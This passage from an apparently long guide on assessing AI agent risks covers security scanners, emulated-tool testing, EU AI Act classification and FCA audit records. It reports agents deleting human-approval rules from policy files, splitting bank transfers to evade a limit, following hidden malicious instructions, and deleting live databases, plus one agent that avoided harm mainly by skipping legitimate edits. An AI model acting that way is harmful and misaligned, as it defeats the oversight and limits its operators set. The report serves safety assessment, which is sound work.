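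Some tools from 2026 have better evaluations. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that checks Python code and MCP settings for problems such as exposed passwords and overly broad file access. They tested it on 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities that experts had marked. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10. Zhang and colleagues assembled the samples themselves, so the scanner may do less well on unfamiliar code.

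An attacker also can't always reach a weakness in the code. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen et al., 2026) therefore runs the agent to check whether each suspected weakness leads to a real security violation. On five popular coding agents, the tool proposed an average of 14 attack paths per agent and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities in total, equal to about 63% of the paths. Twelve of the reported issues have received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. On Langflow, a platform for building agents, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while Agent Audit produced no valid findings. An assessor should therefore test a scanner's findings before treating them as real vulnerabilities.

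Both tools look for security flaws, which someone can confirm by triggering them. It is harder to establish whether a risk such as discrimination is relevant to a particular system. In *LITMUS*, Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026) present an IBM tool that searches for published evidence on that question, and they concede that two equally informed experts may disagree. When three experts reviewed 50 of the tool's records, pairs of them agreed 72% of the time on average.

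Tirupathi and colleagues tested LITMUS on 200 anonymised incidents and 120 invented cases in which the risk was supposed to be irrelevant. It recognised 196 of the real risks but flagged 33 of the irrelevant ones. A language model without the search did about as well, recognising 199 and flagging 32. LITMUS had a clearer advantage in its citations, since only a third of the plain model's matched the title of an actual paper. But LITMUS treats a risk as unsupported when it finds no evidence, so it is likely to miss new kinds of agent failure.

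### Testing with emulated tools

Testing can show that a risk predicted in an assessment is real or reveal one that the assessment missed. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, made it much easier to test agents with many different tools. Building a realistic environment for every test is slow, so ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate the tools. If the agent requests a bank transfer, this model writes a plausible reply, and no money moves. Another model then reads the record of the test and scores the agent's safety.

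ToolEmu has 144 test cases covering 311 tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's instructions are harmless but leave out important details, so an agent that guesses can cause damage. ToolEmu is therefore useful for finding accidents that involve no attacker. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent in the original study failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. The agents tested are now old, but the second figure is still a useful warning that roughly three in ten reported failures were false alarms.

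An emulated tool also cannot reveal the real system's permissions. If Replit had tested its coding agent on an emulated database, the test would not have shown that development and live data shared one database. Emulation is therefore best for an early, broad search, and the team should then repeat the important tests on an isolated copy of the real system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping two isolated environments, one to test whether the agent attempts unsafe actions and another to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its controls.

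### Harm that builds up over several turns

Many tests consist of a single request, but people often work with an agent for an hour. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) contains 157 conversations in which a simulated employee asks an agent to work on office files. The agent can only list, read and write files. Most conversations begin with harmless tasks and later include a dangerous request, while 22 contain only legitimate requests.

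In one example, the agent explains a company's software release policy to an employee and raises a testing requirement from 80% to 90%. The employee mentions a deadline, then asks the agent to remove the requirement for human approval. The agent fails if the policy file no longer requires approval, regardless of what the agent tells the employee.

Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In the scenarios about loss of control, which include the approval example, the average was 93.3%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that these requests look like routine office edits, so models may miss their significance.

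Dangerous requests succeeded more often after several harmless turns than on the first turn. This fits the idea that gradual build-up weakens an agent's resistance, but the conversations also differed in what they asked for, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Each model also went through each conversation only once. Whatever the exact rates, an assessor should look for safety rules in files the agent can edit and move them to where it can't edit them.

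### Identifying a risk and acting anyway

A model can correctly describe an action as dangerous and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave nine models three tests based on each of 328 risky episodes from ToolEmu.

| Test | What the model had to do | Pass rates |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a briefly described action is risky | 98.5–99.7% |
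| Identification | Find the risk in a full record of an agent's actions | 60.4–88.4% |
| Execution | Continue the task without doing anything risky | 4.9–25.6% |

The gap is large, but the study's design exaggerates it. Tang and colleagues chose episodes in which agents had already behaved dangerously, so the execution scores don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary work. Every episode was also risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the knowledge and identification tests.

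Newer models still sometimes identify a danger and fail to avoid it. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan et al., 2026) tested agents on ordinary tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the material. In one configuration, GLM-5.2 explicitly identified the danger in 92.2% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 54.7%. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested agents on risky third-party add-ons, with more encouraging results. GPT-5.4 gave a warning and completed the task safely 73.76% of the time. An assessor still shouldn't lower a likelihood score because the model gives good answers about safety in a chat.

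### What a test result adds to a register entry

Many scores in a risk register rest on assumptions that a test could check. In their sample register for Researcher, Khoo and colleagues give a likelihood score of 1 to the risk from unfiltered user text in the agent's instructions, because markers separate that text from the system's instructions. A tester could write requests designed to get past those markers, then attach the results to the register entry.

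An assessor might have scored unlawful emails as unlikely for the asset manager because the instructions stated who was eligible. In Voroshilov's simulation, such an agent still broke the rule in 4 of 15 runs, which would justify a higher score and a technical control. The entry should record attempts as well as completed harm. In the runs where a separate check blocked every unlawful email, recording only "no unlawful emails" would hide how much the firm depended on that check.

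The number of runs also matters. If an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Fifteen clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 18%, while 300 would reduce the limit to about 1%. This assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. For example, the 328 cases in *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for workplace agents, come from only 76 tasks, so they provide less evidence than 328 unrelated cases would. Clean runs also do not measure the impact of a failure, so a catastrophic risk should keep its impact score however well the agent performs.

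### Why a passed test does not carry over

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) compares how models respond to the same requests and rules with and without tools. The rules limited each bank transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment. As a chatbot, Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules. With a transfer tool, it made or attempted prohibited transfers in 63% of ordinary scenarios and 85% of ambiguous ones. In one example, an agent sent $2,000 as two payments of $1,000. Llama 3.1 is an older model, and newer models may break the rules much less often, but the experiment shows why testing a model as a chatbot is not enough to approve it as an agent.

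Results can also change when both versions have tools. Bai and colleagues ran the same models in different harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools, memory and permissions). Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot, but MiniMax M3 was safer in OpenClaw. *AgentS4D* also concludes, from 6,560 runs of 20 combinations, that testers should evaluate the harness and model together.

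A lower failure rate may only mean that the agent is doing less of its work. When Bisconti and colleagues moved GPT-5.3 Codex from their own harness to OpenAI's Codex, unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the agent also rarely made the legitimate edits. A useful test therefore also includes harmless tasks that the agent should complete.

Published benchmark scores cannot replace tests of the actual configuration. In their review of benchmarks, Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no evidence that the rankings agreed. An organisation should repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools or permissions. This applies even when it removes a tool, because some agents choose a more powerful one when their usual tool is unavailable.

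### Shared blind spots

If the assessing model is the same as the agent's model, or similar to it, both may overlook the same danger, a problem Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse. The evidence suggests that this worry is justified but that same-model checking is still useful. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of each agent's model review proposed actions with the help of a short summary of the situation. GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test rose from 9.1% to 72.3%, compared with 53.6% when the agent only received safety instructions. More than a quarter of the cases still failed despite the review.

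Models also do fairly well at judging what an agent has already done. In 89.7% of 360 sampled runs in Bai and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 agreed with fixed checks on whether an attack had succeeded. Models can also describe systems well. In *FLARE* (2026), a tool for testing multi-agent systems, 61 of 64 parts of the model-written specifications matched the correct answers in a double-blind study. But ARCvisor's models have the harder task of predicting what could go wrong, and the pilot did not test their predictions.

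The consistency of automated assessment can make a blind spot worse. If several people assess an organisation's agents, they will probably make different mistakes, and someone may notice the disagreement. A single model could repeat the same mistake in every report. Human approval helps only partly, because it is easier to correct a risk the model has listed than to notice one it has missed.

A reviewer can reduce this problem by ticking the 13 capabilities from the inventory before seeing the model's choices, which should take only a few minutes. ARCvisor also lets an organisation change the models it uses, so the model that scores the risks can come from a different developer than the agent's model. For an agent that can do little damage, the time saved probably justifies starting from the model's draft. If an agent could cause severe harm, experts should first write their own list of risks,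 then use ARCvisor to look for any they missed.

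## How a configuration is classified under EU law

The EU AI Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose, which is the use its provider describes in the instructions, marketing and technical documents. Test results can therefore change an agent's risk scores but not its class. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it passes every test, while the provider of an agent that can delete a company's database may have very few duties under the Act.

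Companies outside the EU also have to comply if they place an agent on the EU market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### No separate category for agents

The Act doesn't define "agent". The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, but the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. An agent that calls tools clearly meets this definition. Nannini and colleagues consider the lack of a separate definition for agents deliberate, because a definition based on function doesn't need updating whenever the architecture changes.

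The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary". In April 2026 its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes showing which technologies a certification body is competent to assess. The code does not affect an agent's risk class.

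Two sets of rules apply when an agent is built on another company's model. The model's provider must supply technical documentation, and the agent's provider must account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. A model's autonomy and tool use can count towards classifying it as a model with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for the model's provider but doesn't make every agent built on the model high-risk.

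### Four questions about an agent

An assessor can classify most agents by asking four questions in order.

| Question | Result if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does Article 5 prohibit what the agent does? | Nobody may offer or use it for that purpose |
| Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs a third-party assessment? (Article 6(1) and Annex I) | High-risk |
| Does its intended purpose include a use listed in Annex III? (Article 6(2)) | High-risk, unless an exemption applies |
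| Does it interact with people or generate content? (Article 50) | Transparency duties, in addition to any others |

If every answer is no, the Act requires little beyond measures to support staff's understanding of AI. Other laws may still apply.

#### Prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents. For example, a sales agent might learn that it closes more deals when it pressures people in financial distress. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers a system's effects as well as its objectives, so the company could not defend itself by saying it had only asked for more sales.

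The ninth ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break the ban unintentionally if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The test is based on the system's design and capabilities, so an assessor should repeat it when someone gives an agent an image generator.

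#### High-risk uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses listed within each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes agents that assess people's creditworthiness but not those that assess only companies, even if both read financial records and produce a score.

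The product route in Annex I matters most for agents in regulated equipment. A clinical agent that suggests diagnoses is likely to be a medical device and therefore high-risk. The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route by excluding systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

A provider can exempt an Annex III system that does only one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work a person has already completed, a check for departures from past decisions, or preparation for an assessment. Sorting school applications by grade level is a narrow procedural task because it involves no judgement about the applicants, but ranking the applications would not qualify.

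These exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance or reliability. Most agents that score CVs are therefore excluded. A provider that relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database.

#### Transparency duties

Under Article 50, a provider must design an agent so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with some exceptions, such as help with routine editing. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when a system recognises their emotions or categorises them biometrically.

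These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidelines on them about two weeks earlier, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). Most organisations need to deal with these duties now because most business agents talk to people or write text.

### What the draft guidelines would change

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. As of early December, it does not appear to have done so. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft is still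 worth reading for organisations, since national authorities are likely to follow the Commission's interpretation.

#### General-purpose agents

DLA Piper (2026) notes that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because a user could apply them to a listed use. Under the draft, this depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider describes it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of its intended purpose and the tool is high-risk. This applies particularly where the tool's functions make such uses feasible and foreseeable.

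To avoid a high-risk classification by excluding a use, a provider has to state the exclusion clearly and consistently in all its materials, not just in its terms of service. If the terms prohibit using the agent for recruitment but an advertisement shows a manager asking it to pick the best candidates, the agent would still be high-risk.

Nannini and colleagues describe the same choice for companies that sell platforms for building agents. These companies can exclude sensitive uses both contractually and technically, or they can design for the strictest class they can foresee. Adding a technical restriction, such as blocking the agent from connecting to software that manages job applications, would be more convincing than a contract alone because it makes the excluded use harder.

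#### Human approval and linked agents

Under the draft, an agent can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. It can help to show that the system's task is merely preparatory, but adding an approval step isn't enough on its own to take a system out of the high-risk class. This is sensible, because otherwise applicants would lose their protection even if a manager clicked "approve" on every ranking.

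Several systems can also count as one. Suppose one agent extracts qualifications from CVs, another compares them with the job description, and a third offers interview slots to the closest matches. Each might look procedural, but together they decide who gets an interview. The draft would treat the combination as one high-risk system, and it lists agentic systems as a possible case of this. A procedural tool can keep its exemption if it is separable from the rest and doesn't contribute to the decision.

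The draft is inconsistent about how broadly this applies. Under one paragraph, linked agents are considered together when they serve a high-risk purpose. A later paragraph, which refers back to a passage on an unrelated subject, could mean that any component of an agentic system loses the exemption. The narrower reading makes more sense, since the broader one could make a simple file converter high-risk just because an agent uses it for a listed task.

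### Duties of the provider and deployer

The table gives the main duties for a high-risk agent.

| Stage | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks; prepare technical documentation; build in logging and human oversight; assess conformity with the Act | Assign trained people to oversee the agent; in some cases, assess its impact on fundamental rights |
| During use | Monitor the agent and report serious incidents | Follow the provider's instructions; monitor the agent; keep its logs; inform workers and people subject to its decisions |

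For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The main exception is biometrics, where an outside body may have to take part. A recruitment agent can therefore reach the market without any outsider checking the provider's reasoning.

A company that builds an agent for its own use is both provider and deployer. A deployer can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a company that starts using a general office assistant to rank job applicants could take on all the provider's duties, even if it doesn't change the code.

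A customer in this position may get little help from the vendor. The original provider normally has to give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The Digital Omnibus spelled out this help and added fines for providers that withhold it. But the original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The HR department would then have to document the system, and the vendor could lawfully refuse to help. A customer should therefore check the vendor's exclusions before assigning an agent to a new task.

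The provider of a high-risk agent must also have written agreements with the suppliers of the agent's tools, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt. An agent that relies on open-source tool servers may therefore have several important components whose developers are not required to give the provider this information or access.

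### When the duties apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of content from generative systems that were already on the market before August |
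| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk products in Annex I |

These dates come from the text in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. Few agents are likely to stay exempt for long, because developers often change their models and tools.

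### From actions to laws

An agent can be subject to other laws besides the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues determine which laws apply from three variables: the agent's domain, the external actions it takes, and the people whose rights those actions affect. They use this method on nine common categories of agent.

| Category | Likely position under the AI Act | Other EU laws that may apply |
|---|---|---|
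| Customer service | Transparency duties; high-risk if it is part of certain credit or insurance decisions | Data protection (GDPR); Digital Services Act |
| Recruitment | High-risk | GDPR |
| Coding | Transparency duties | Cyber Resilience Act |
| Finance and accounting | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness | GDPR; investment rules |
| Sales and marketing | Transparency duties | GDPR; electronic marketing rules; Digital Services Act |
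| Research | Transparency duties; more if it informs high-risk decisions | Copyright; Data Act; Cyber Resilience Act |
| IT operations | High-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure | Cyber Resilience Act; network security rules (NIS2) |
| Healthcare | High-risk as a medical device | Medical device rules; GDPR |
| Personal assistant | Transparency duties | GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act |

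The categories are a good starting point but too broad to determine an agent's class, so the assessor has to look at the agent's individual actions. The paper labels healthcare agents high-risk by definition, but its examples include managing appointments. An agent that only managed appointments would probably not be a medical device.

The next table does this for three agents. Nannini and colleagues list the laws by category, and the table matches them to particular actions.

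| Agent | Action | Law to check |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop's support agent | Replies to a customer | AI Act, Article 50 |
| | Looks up past orders | GDPR |
| | Issues a refund | Payment services rules, mainly through the payment company |
| | Posts an answer on a public forum | Digital Services Act |
| Recruitment agent | Ranks CVs | AI Act, Annex III; GDPR |
| | Interviews applicants by chat | AI Act, Annex III and Article 50; GDPR |
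| | Rejects applicants without a person's involvement | GDPR, Article 22; AI Act, Annex III |
| | Books interviews | GDPR; AI Act, Annex III if the order depends on applicants' attributes |
| Coding agent | Discusses a task with a developer | AI Act, Article 50, unless it is obvious that the developer is using AI |
| | Reads customer records to find a bug | GDPR |
| | Releases code into a product that the company sells | Cyber Resilience Act |
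| | Changes the servers of an essential service | NIS2 |

The GDPR appears under all three agents because almost any useful business agent handles names, emails or other personal data. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a job applicant. Genuine human involvement can take a decision outside Article 22, whereas it does not change a system's classification under the AI Act.

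The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software products. A coding agent that only writes internal reports may never trigger it, but could once it can release code into a commercial product. One new permission can thus make another law apply without changing the agent's AI Act class. If the agent itself is both high-risk and subject to the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's security conditions also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

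Each entry is a reason to ask a lawyer whether the law applies. The paper makes its mapping part of a twelve-step compliance sequence for providers, based on an inventory of the agent's actions. No organisation has yet tested whether the sequence produces correct classifications, but tracing each action to the laws it may trigger is still more reliable than asking which laws apply to "an AI agent", because a lawyer can check each link separately.

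### What Article 9 requires

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risk throughout the system's life. The provider must:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate those risks, including under reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate further risks that appear in data from monitoring after release.
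4. Adopt targeted measures, so that the residual risk is acceptable.

The Act's definition of foreseeable misuse includes uses that result from interaction with other AI systems, so a provider has to consider failures that appear only when agents work together.

Article 9 doesn't specify a method, so a provider could identify risks using capabilities, threat modelling or STPA, as long as the result covers the required kinds of harm. Security lists alone would not be enough, because an agent can discriminate against applicants without any attacker. The ARC Framework's hazards would also need some additions, because they include harm to users, but an applicant whom a recruitment agent wrongly rejects may never have used the agent.

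In other respects Article 9 covers less than a company's own risk register should. It doesn't require a provider to address purely commercial losses, such as an agent paying the same invoice twice. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving deployers adequate information, so it may not cover those a deployer creates by granting excessive permissions.

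#### The draft standard

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard for Article 9, called prEN 18228. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risk-related characteristics. For an agent, this means recording which actions need a person's approval.

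In early 2026 the draft had not reached public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, and more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of it were under review. The standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only the quality management standard had been published and the rest were still in development.

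Providers therefore can't yet rely on prEN 18228. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is not a substitute, because certification under it creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. For now, providers should work directly from Article 9, whose text is settled, and expect to adjust their format later.

### Whether the Act suits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly depends on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it enters use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clear role. They think these assumptions work for much conventional AI but become "brittle" for agents that act and adapt on their own.

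Their main illustration is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. After improvements, the agent did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is good evidence that success in one setting may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence against the Act's high-risk rules, because those rules wouldn't apply to a vending machine that sells snacks.

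Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that the Act is difficult to apply to agents, but argue that its existing rules already address the main risks in principle and that earlier critics neglected the standards and product-safety procedures that put those rules into practice. However, they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace.

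That exception brings the two papers closer together than they first appear. Before release, a provider has to show that its system meets the requirements, and the evidence is useful only while it still describes the system. If an agent uses a fixed model version and an approved list of tools, and keeps no memory between sessions, the provider can test it and record every change. If an agent finds its own tools and its behaviour changes as its memory grows, the test results may soon no longer describe it. The Act's assumptions are reasonable only for the first kind of agent, so the provider's design choices largely determine whether the Act is workable.

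Traceability doesn't resolve every objection. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that deployers know too little about the systems they buy and that regulators lack the expertise and money to supervise agents. Both problems would remain even if an agent never changed. Nannini and colleagues cite a report from The Future Society, a policy organisation, which predicts that the technical standards will probably not fully address risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati both work there, so the report isn't independent support for their view.

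Nobody can settle the dispute with enforcement records yet, because the high-risk duties have not started to apply. Until they do, a provider of a high-risk agent should avoid any adaptation it can't log and explain.

### Where technical risk and legal class part ways

Removing an agent's write access rules out some failures, as Bisconti and colleagues point out, but it usually does not change the agent's legal class.

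| Change to the configuration | Technical risk | AI Act class |
|---|---|---|
| A CV-ranking agent loses permission to edit records | Falls | Still high-risk |
| A person must approve each of its rankings | Probably falls | Still high-risk |
| A coding agent gains permission to delete live databases | Rises sharply | Usually unchanged |
| An HR department uses a general office assistant to rank applicants | Unfair decisions become possible, though the tools are the same | Becomes high-risk |

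The difference is reasonable, because the Act protects people's health, safety and rights, and an unfair ranking can harm an applicant even if the agent has no dangerous tools. A company also has to protect its data, money and customers from failures that the Act doesn't cover. If the asset manager in Voroshilov's simulation had been in the EU, its agent would probably have been subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act, even though it emailed people without their consent. The relevant rules would have been those on data protection and electronic marketing.

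The risk register should therefore record the technical score and the legal class separately, with a reason for each. A high-risk class should trigger the required legal work even if the technical score is low. A lower class should never be a reason to skip a technical review, because a company that reviewed its agents in order of legal class would probably have left a coding agent like the one at PocketOS until last.

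## Building a record an auditor can check, and keeping it current

An organisation that has scored an agent's risks and worked out its legal class still has to show an outsider how it reached those results and that they describe the agent it is running today. Financial supervisors are a good guide to what this record should contain, because they have begun to say what they expect from firms that use agents.

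### What supervisors ask to see

On 19 October 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). It drew them from its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and its AI Lab, which helps firms develop and test AI products. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a report republished in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), says the examples cover the treatment of consumers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep important services running through a disruption).

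*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. The regulator also sees a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it detected at more than 200 firms. That figure covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how well firms govern their agents.

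The FCA's expectations for agents followed on 24 November. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, whether the firm built the system or bought it. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks the systems create and what controls they need. *Deploying AI in financial services in the UK*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists in more practical terms what a firm should be able to prove under the existing rules. The first three questions below come from the FCA's expectations and the other three from Kennedys.

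| Question from a supervisor | Where the answer should be |
|---|---|
| How much autonomy does the agent have? | The approval points in the inventory |
| What risks does it create? | The risk register |
| Do the controls work in real time and under stress? | Test results, including tests with a connected system out of action |
| Who owns the process? | A named person in each row of the register |
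| Who approved it before deployment? | A dated acceptance of the residual risk |
| How would the firm notice drift, errors or harm to customers? | Monitoring limits, and the name of whoever receives the alerts |

Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the FCA's October findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Six days later, the FCA published its expectations for agents, which address part of his complaint. But the expectations that Albu reports do not specify how many tests are enough or how often a firm should repeat them, so a firm has to decide both for itself and record its reasons.

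On 2 September the FCA published observations on "harness engineering", meaning the environment, controls and processes around an AI model (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). These make up most of the configuration an assessor examines.

*Banks Are Embracing AI* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in October US and European regulators were scrutinising banks' AI agents, their cybersecurity safeguards and their ability to recover from serious disruption. The record should include separate evidence of recovery. After the PocketOS deletion, a note that backups exist is very weak evidence compared with a dated test in which staff restored the data from a copy that the agent cannot reach. A bank can also rehearse an examination using the US state examiners' playbook of questions and document lists, which Pape described.

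NIST's work on agents is less settled. In a draft paper on agent identity, NIST asks how to make logs tamper-proof and how to trace an agent's action back to the person who authorised it. In August 2025 it also proposed adapting its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for single-agent and multi-agent systems. Neither project defines an acceptable record, but both suggest that each logged action should be traceable to a particular agent and person.

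### Binding duties and guidance

The FCA has not written special rules for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that UK regulators rely on existing frameworks, including the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives accountable for parts of the business. The record should distinguish these duties from advice about how to meet them.

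| Source | Status |
|---|---|
| Consumer Duty, senior managers regime, operational resilience and outsourcing rules | Binding on the UK firms they cover |
| FCA's October examples and November expectations | Guidance on how existing rules apply |
| FCA's September observations | Information only, with no new rules, guidance or expectations |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Binding on EU financial firms, which must test their systems and keep a register of technology contracts |
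| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties starting in December 2027 |
| NIST's frameworks and ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law requires them |

A firm that treats a duty as advice may break the law. If it records every suggestion as a duty, its staff can't tell which controls they may adapt, and an auditor may fault the firm for missing a requirement that never existed. The firm can prevent both mistakes by adding a "required by" column to its record. It should still give a reason when it departs from guidance, because a supervisor who wrote the guidance will probably ask for one.

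### One row of the record

Each row should form a chain from a part of the configuration to a risk, a score, a control, evidence that the control works, an owner, and the residual risk that somebody has accepted. The table shows two ways of recording the same risk for the asset manager's agent in Voroshilov's simulation. The rate for vague instructions is Voroshilov's result, and the other details are invented.

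| Field | A complete row | A row that would fail an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration element | Contact search, which returns all 415 contacts, and email dispatch, which accepts any address (configuration version 14) | AI assistant |
| Risk | The agent sends marketing to someone who has not consented | Compliance risk |
| Required by | Hong Kong's law on direct marketing | Company policy |
| Score without controls | Impact 4, likelihood 5, because 13 of 15 runs went wrong with vague instructions | Medium |
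| Control | Software outside the model refuses any recipient who is not on the list of eligible clients | Instructions tell the agent to follow the law, and staff review emails |
| Evidence | 300 runs on 14 September 2026: the agent tried to email ineligible people in 80, the check refused every attempt, and all eligible clients got their update | Tested, no issues |
| Score with controls | Impact 4, likelihood 2, because the list updates only overnight | Low |
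| Owner | Head of client communications, by name | AI team |
| Accepted residual risk | A client who withdraws consent during the day could still get an email; the head of compliance accepted this on 21 September, until 14 March 2027 | None |

Even if the agent is safe, the second row fails because nobody outside the team can use it to check. "Compliance risk" doesn't identify what might happen, so an auditor can't judge whether the control would prevent it. The control is also the wrong one, because clear instructions did not reliably prevent this breach in the simulation, and a review of each email's text would miss it. "Tested, no issues" gives no date, version or number of runs. If the "AI team" owns a risk, everyone on the team can assume someone else is watching it.

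The complete row also has a weakness, which an auditor can find because the row gives the numbers. Three hundred runs without an unlawful email suggest a failure rate of no more than about 1% per run. But the check had something to refuse in only 80 of those runs. Dividing 3 by 80, as in the earlier rule for clean tests, gives an upper limit of almost 4% for the check. The company could test the check more thoroughly by submitting addresses to it directly, without the agent. It could submit thousands in a few minutes, including misspelled ones and those of clients who withdrew consent that morning. It should also confirm that the agent has no other way to send email.

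Naming an owner matters most when the agent comes from a vendor. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) summarises the regulator's view that AI does not dilute senior managers' accountability, even where a firm has outsourced the system. The owner therefore needs enough authority to switch the agent off. If an engineer can repair the check but can't stop the emails, the record should name the engineer as the contact for the control and someone who can stop the emails as the owner of the risk.

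### How an auditor tests it

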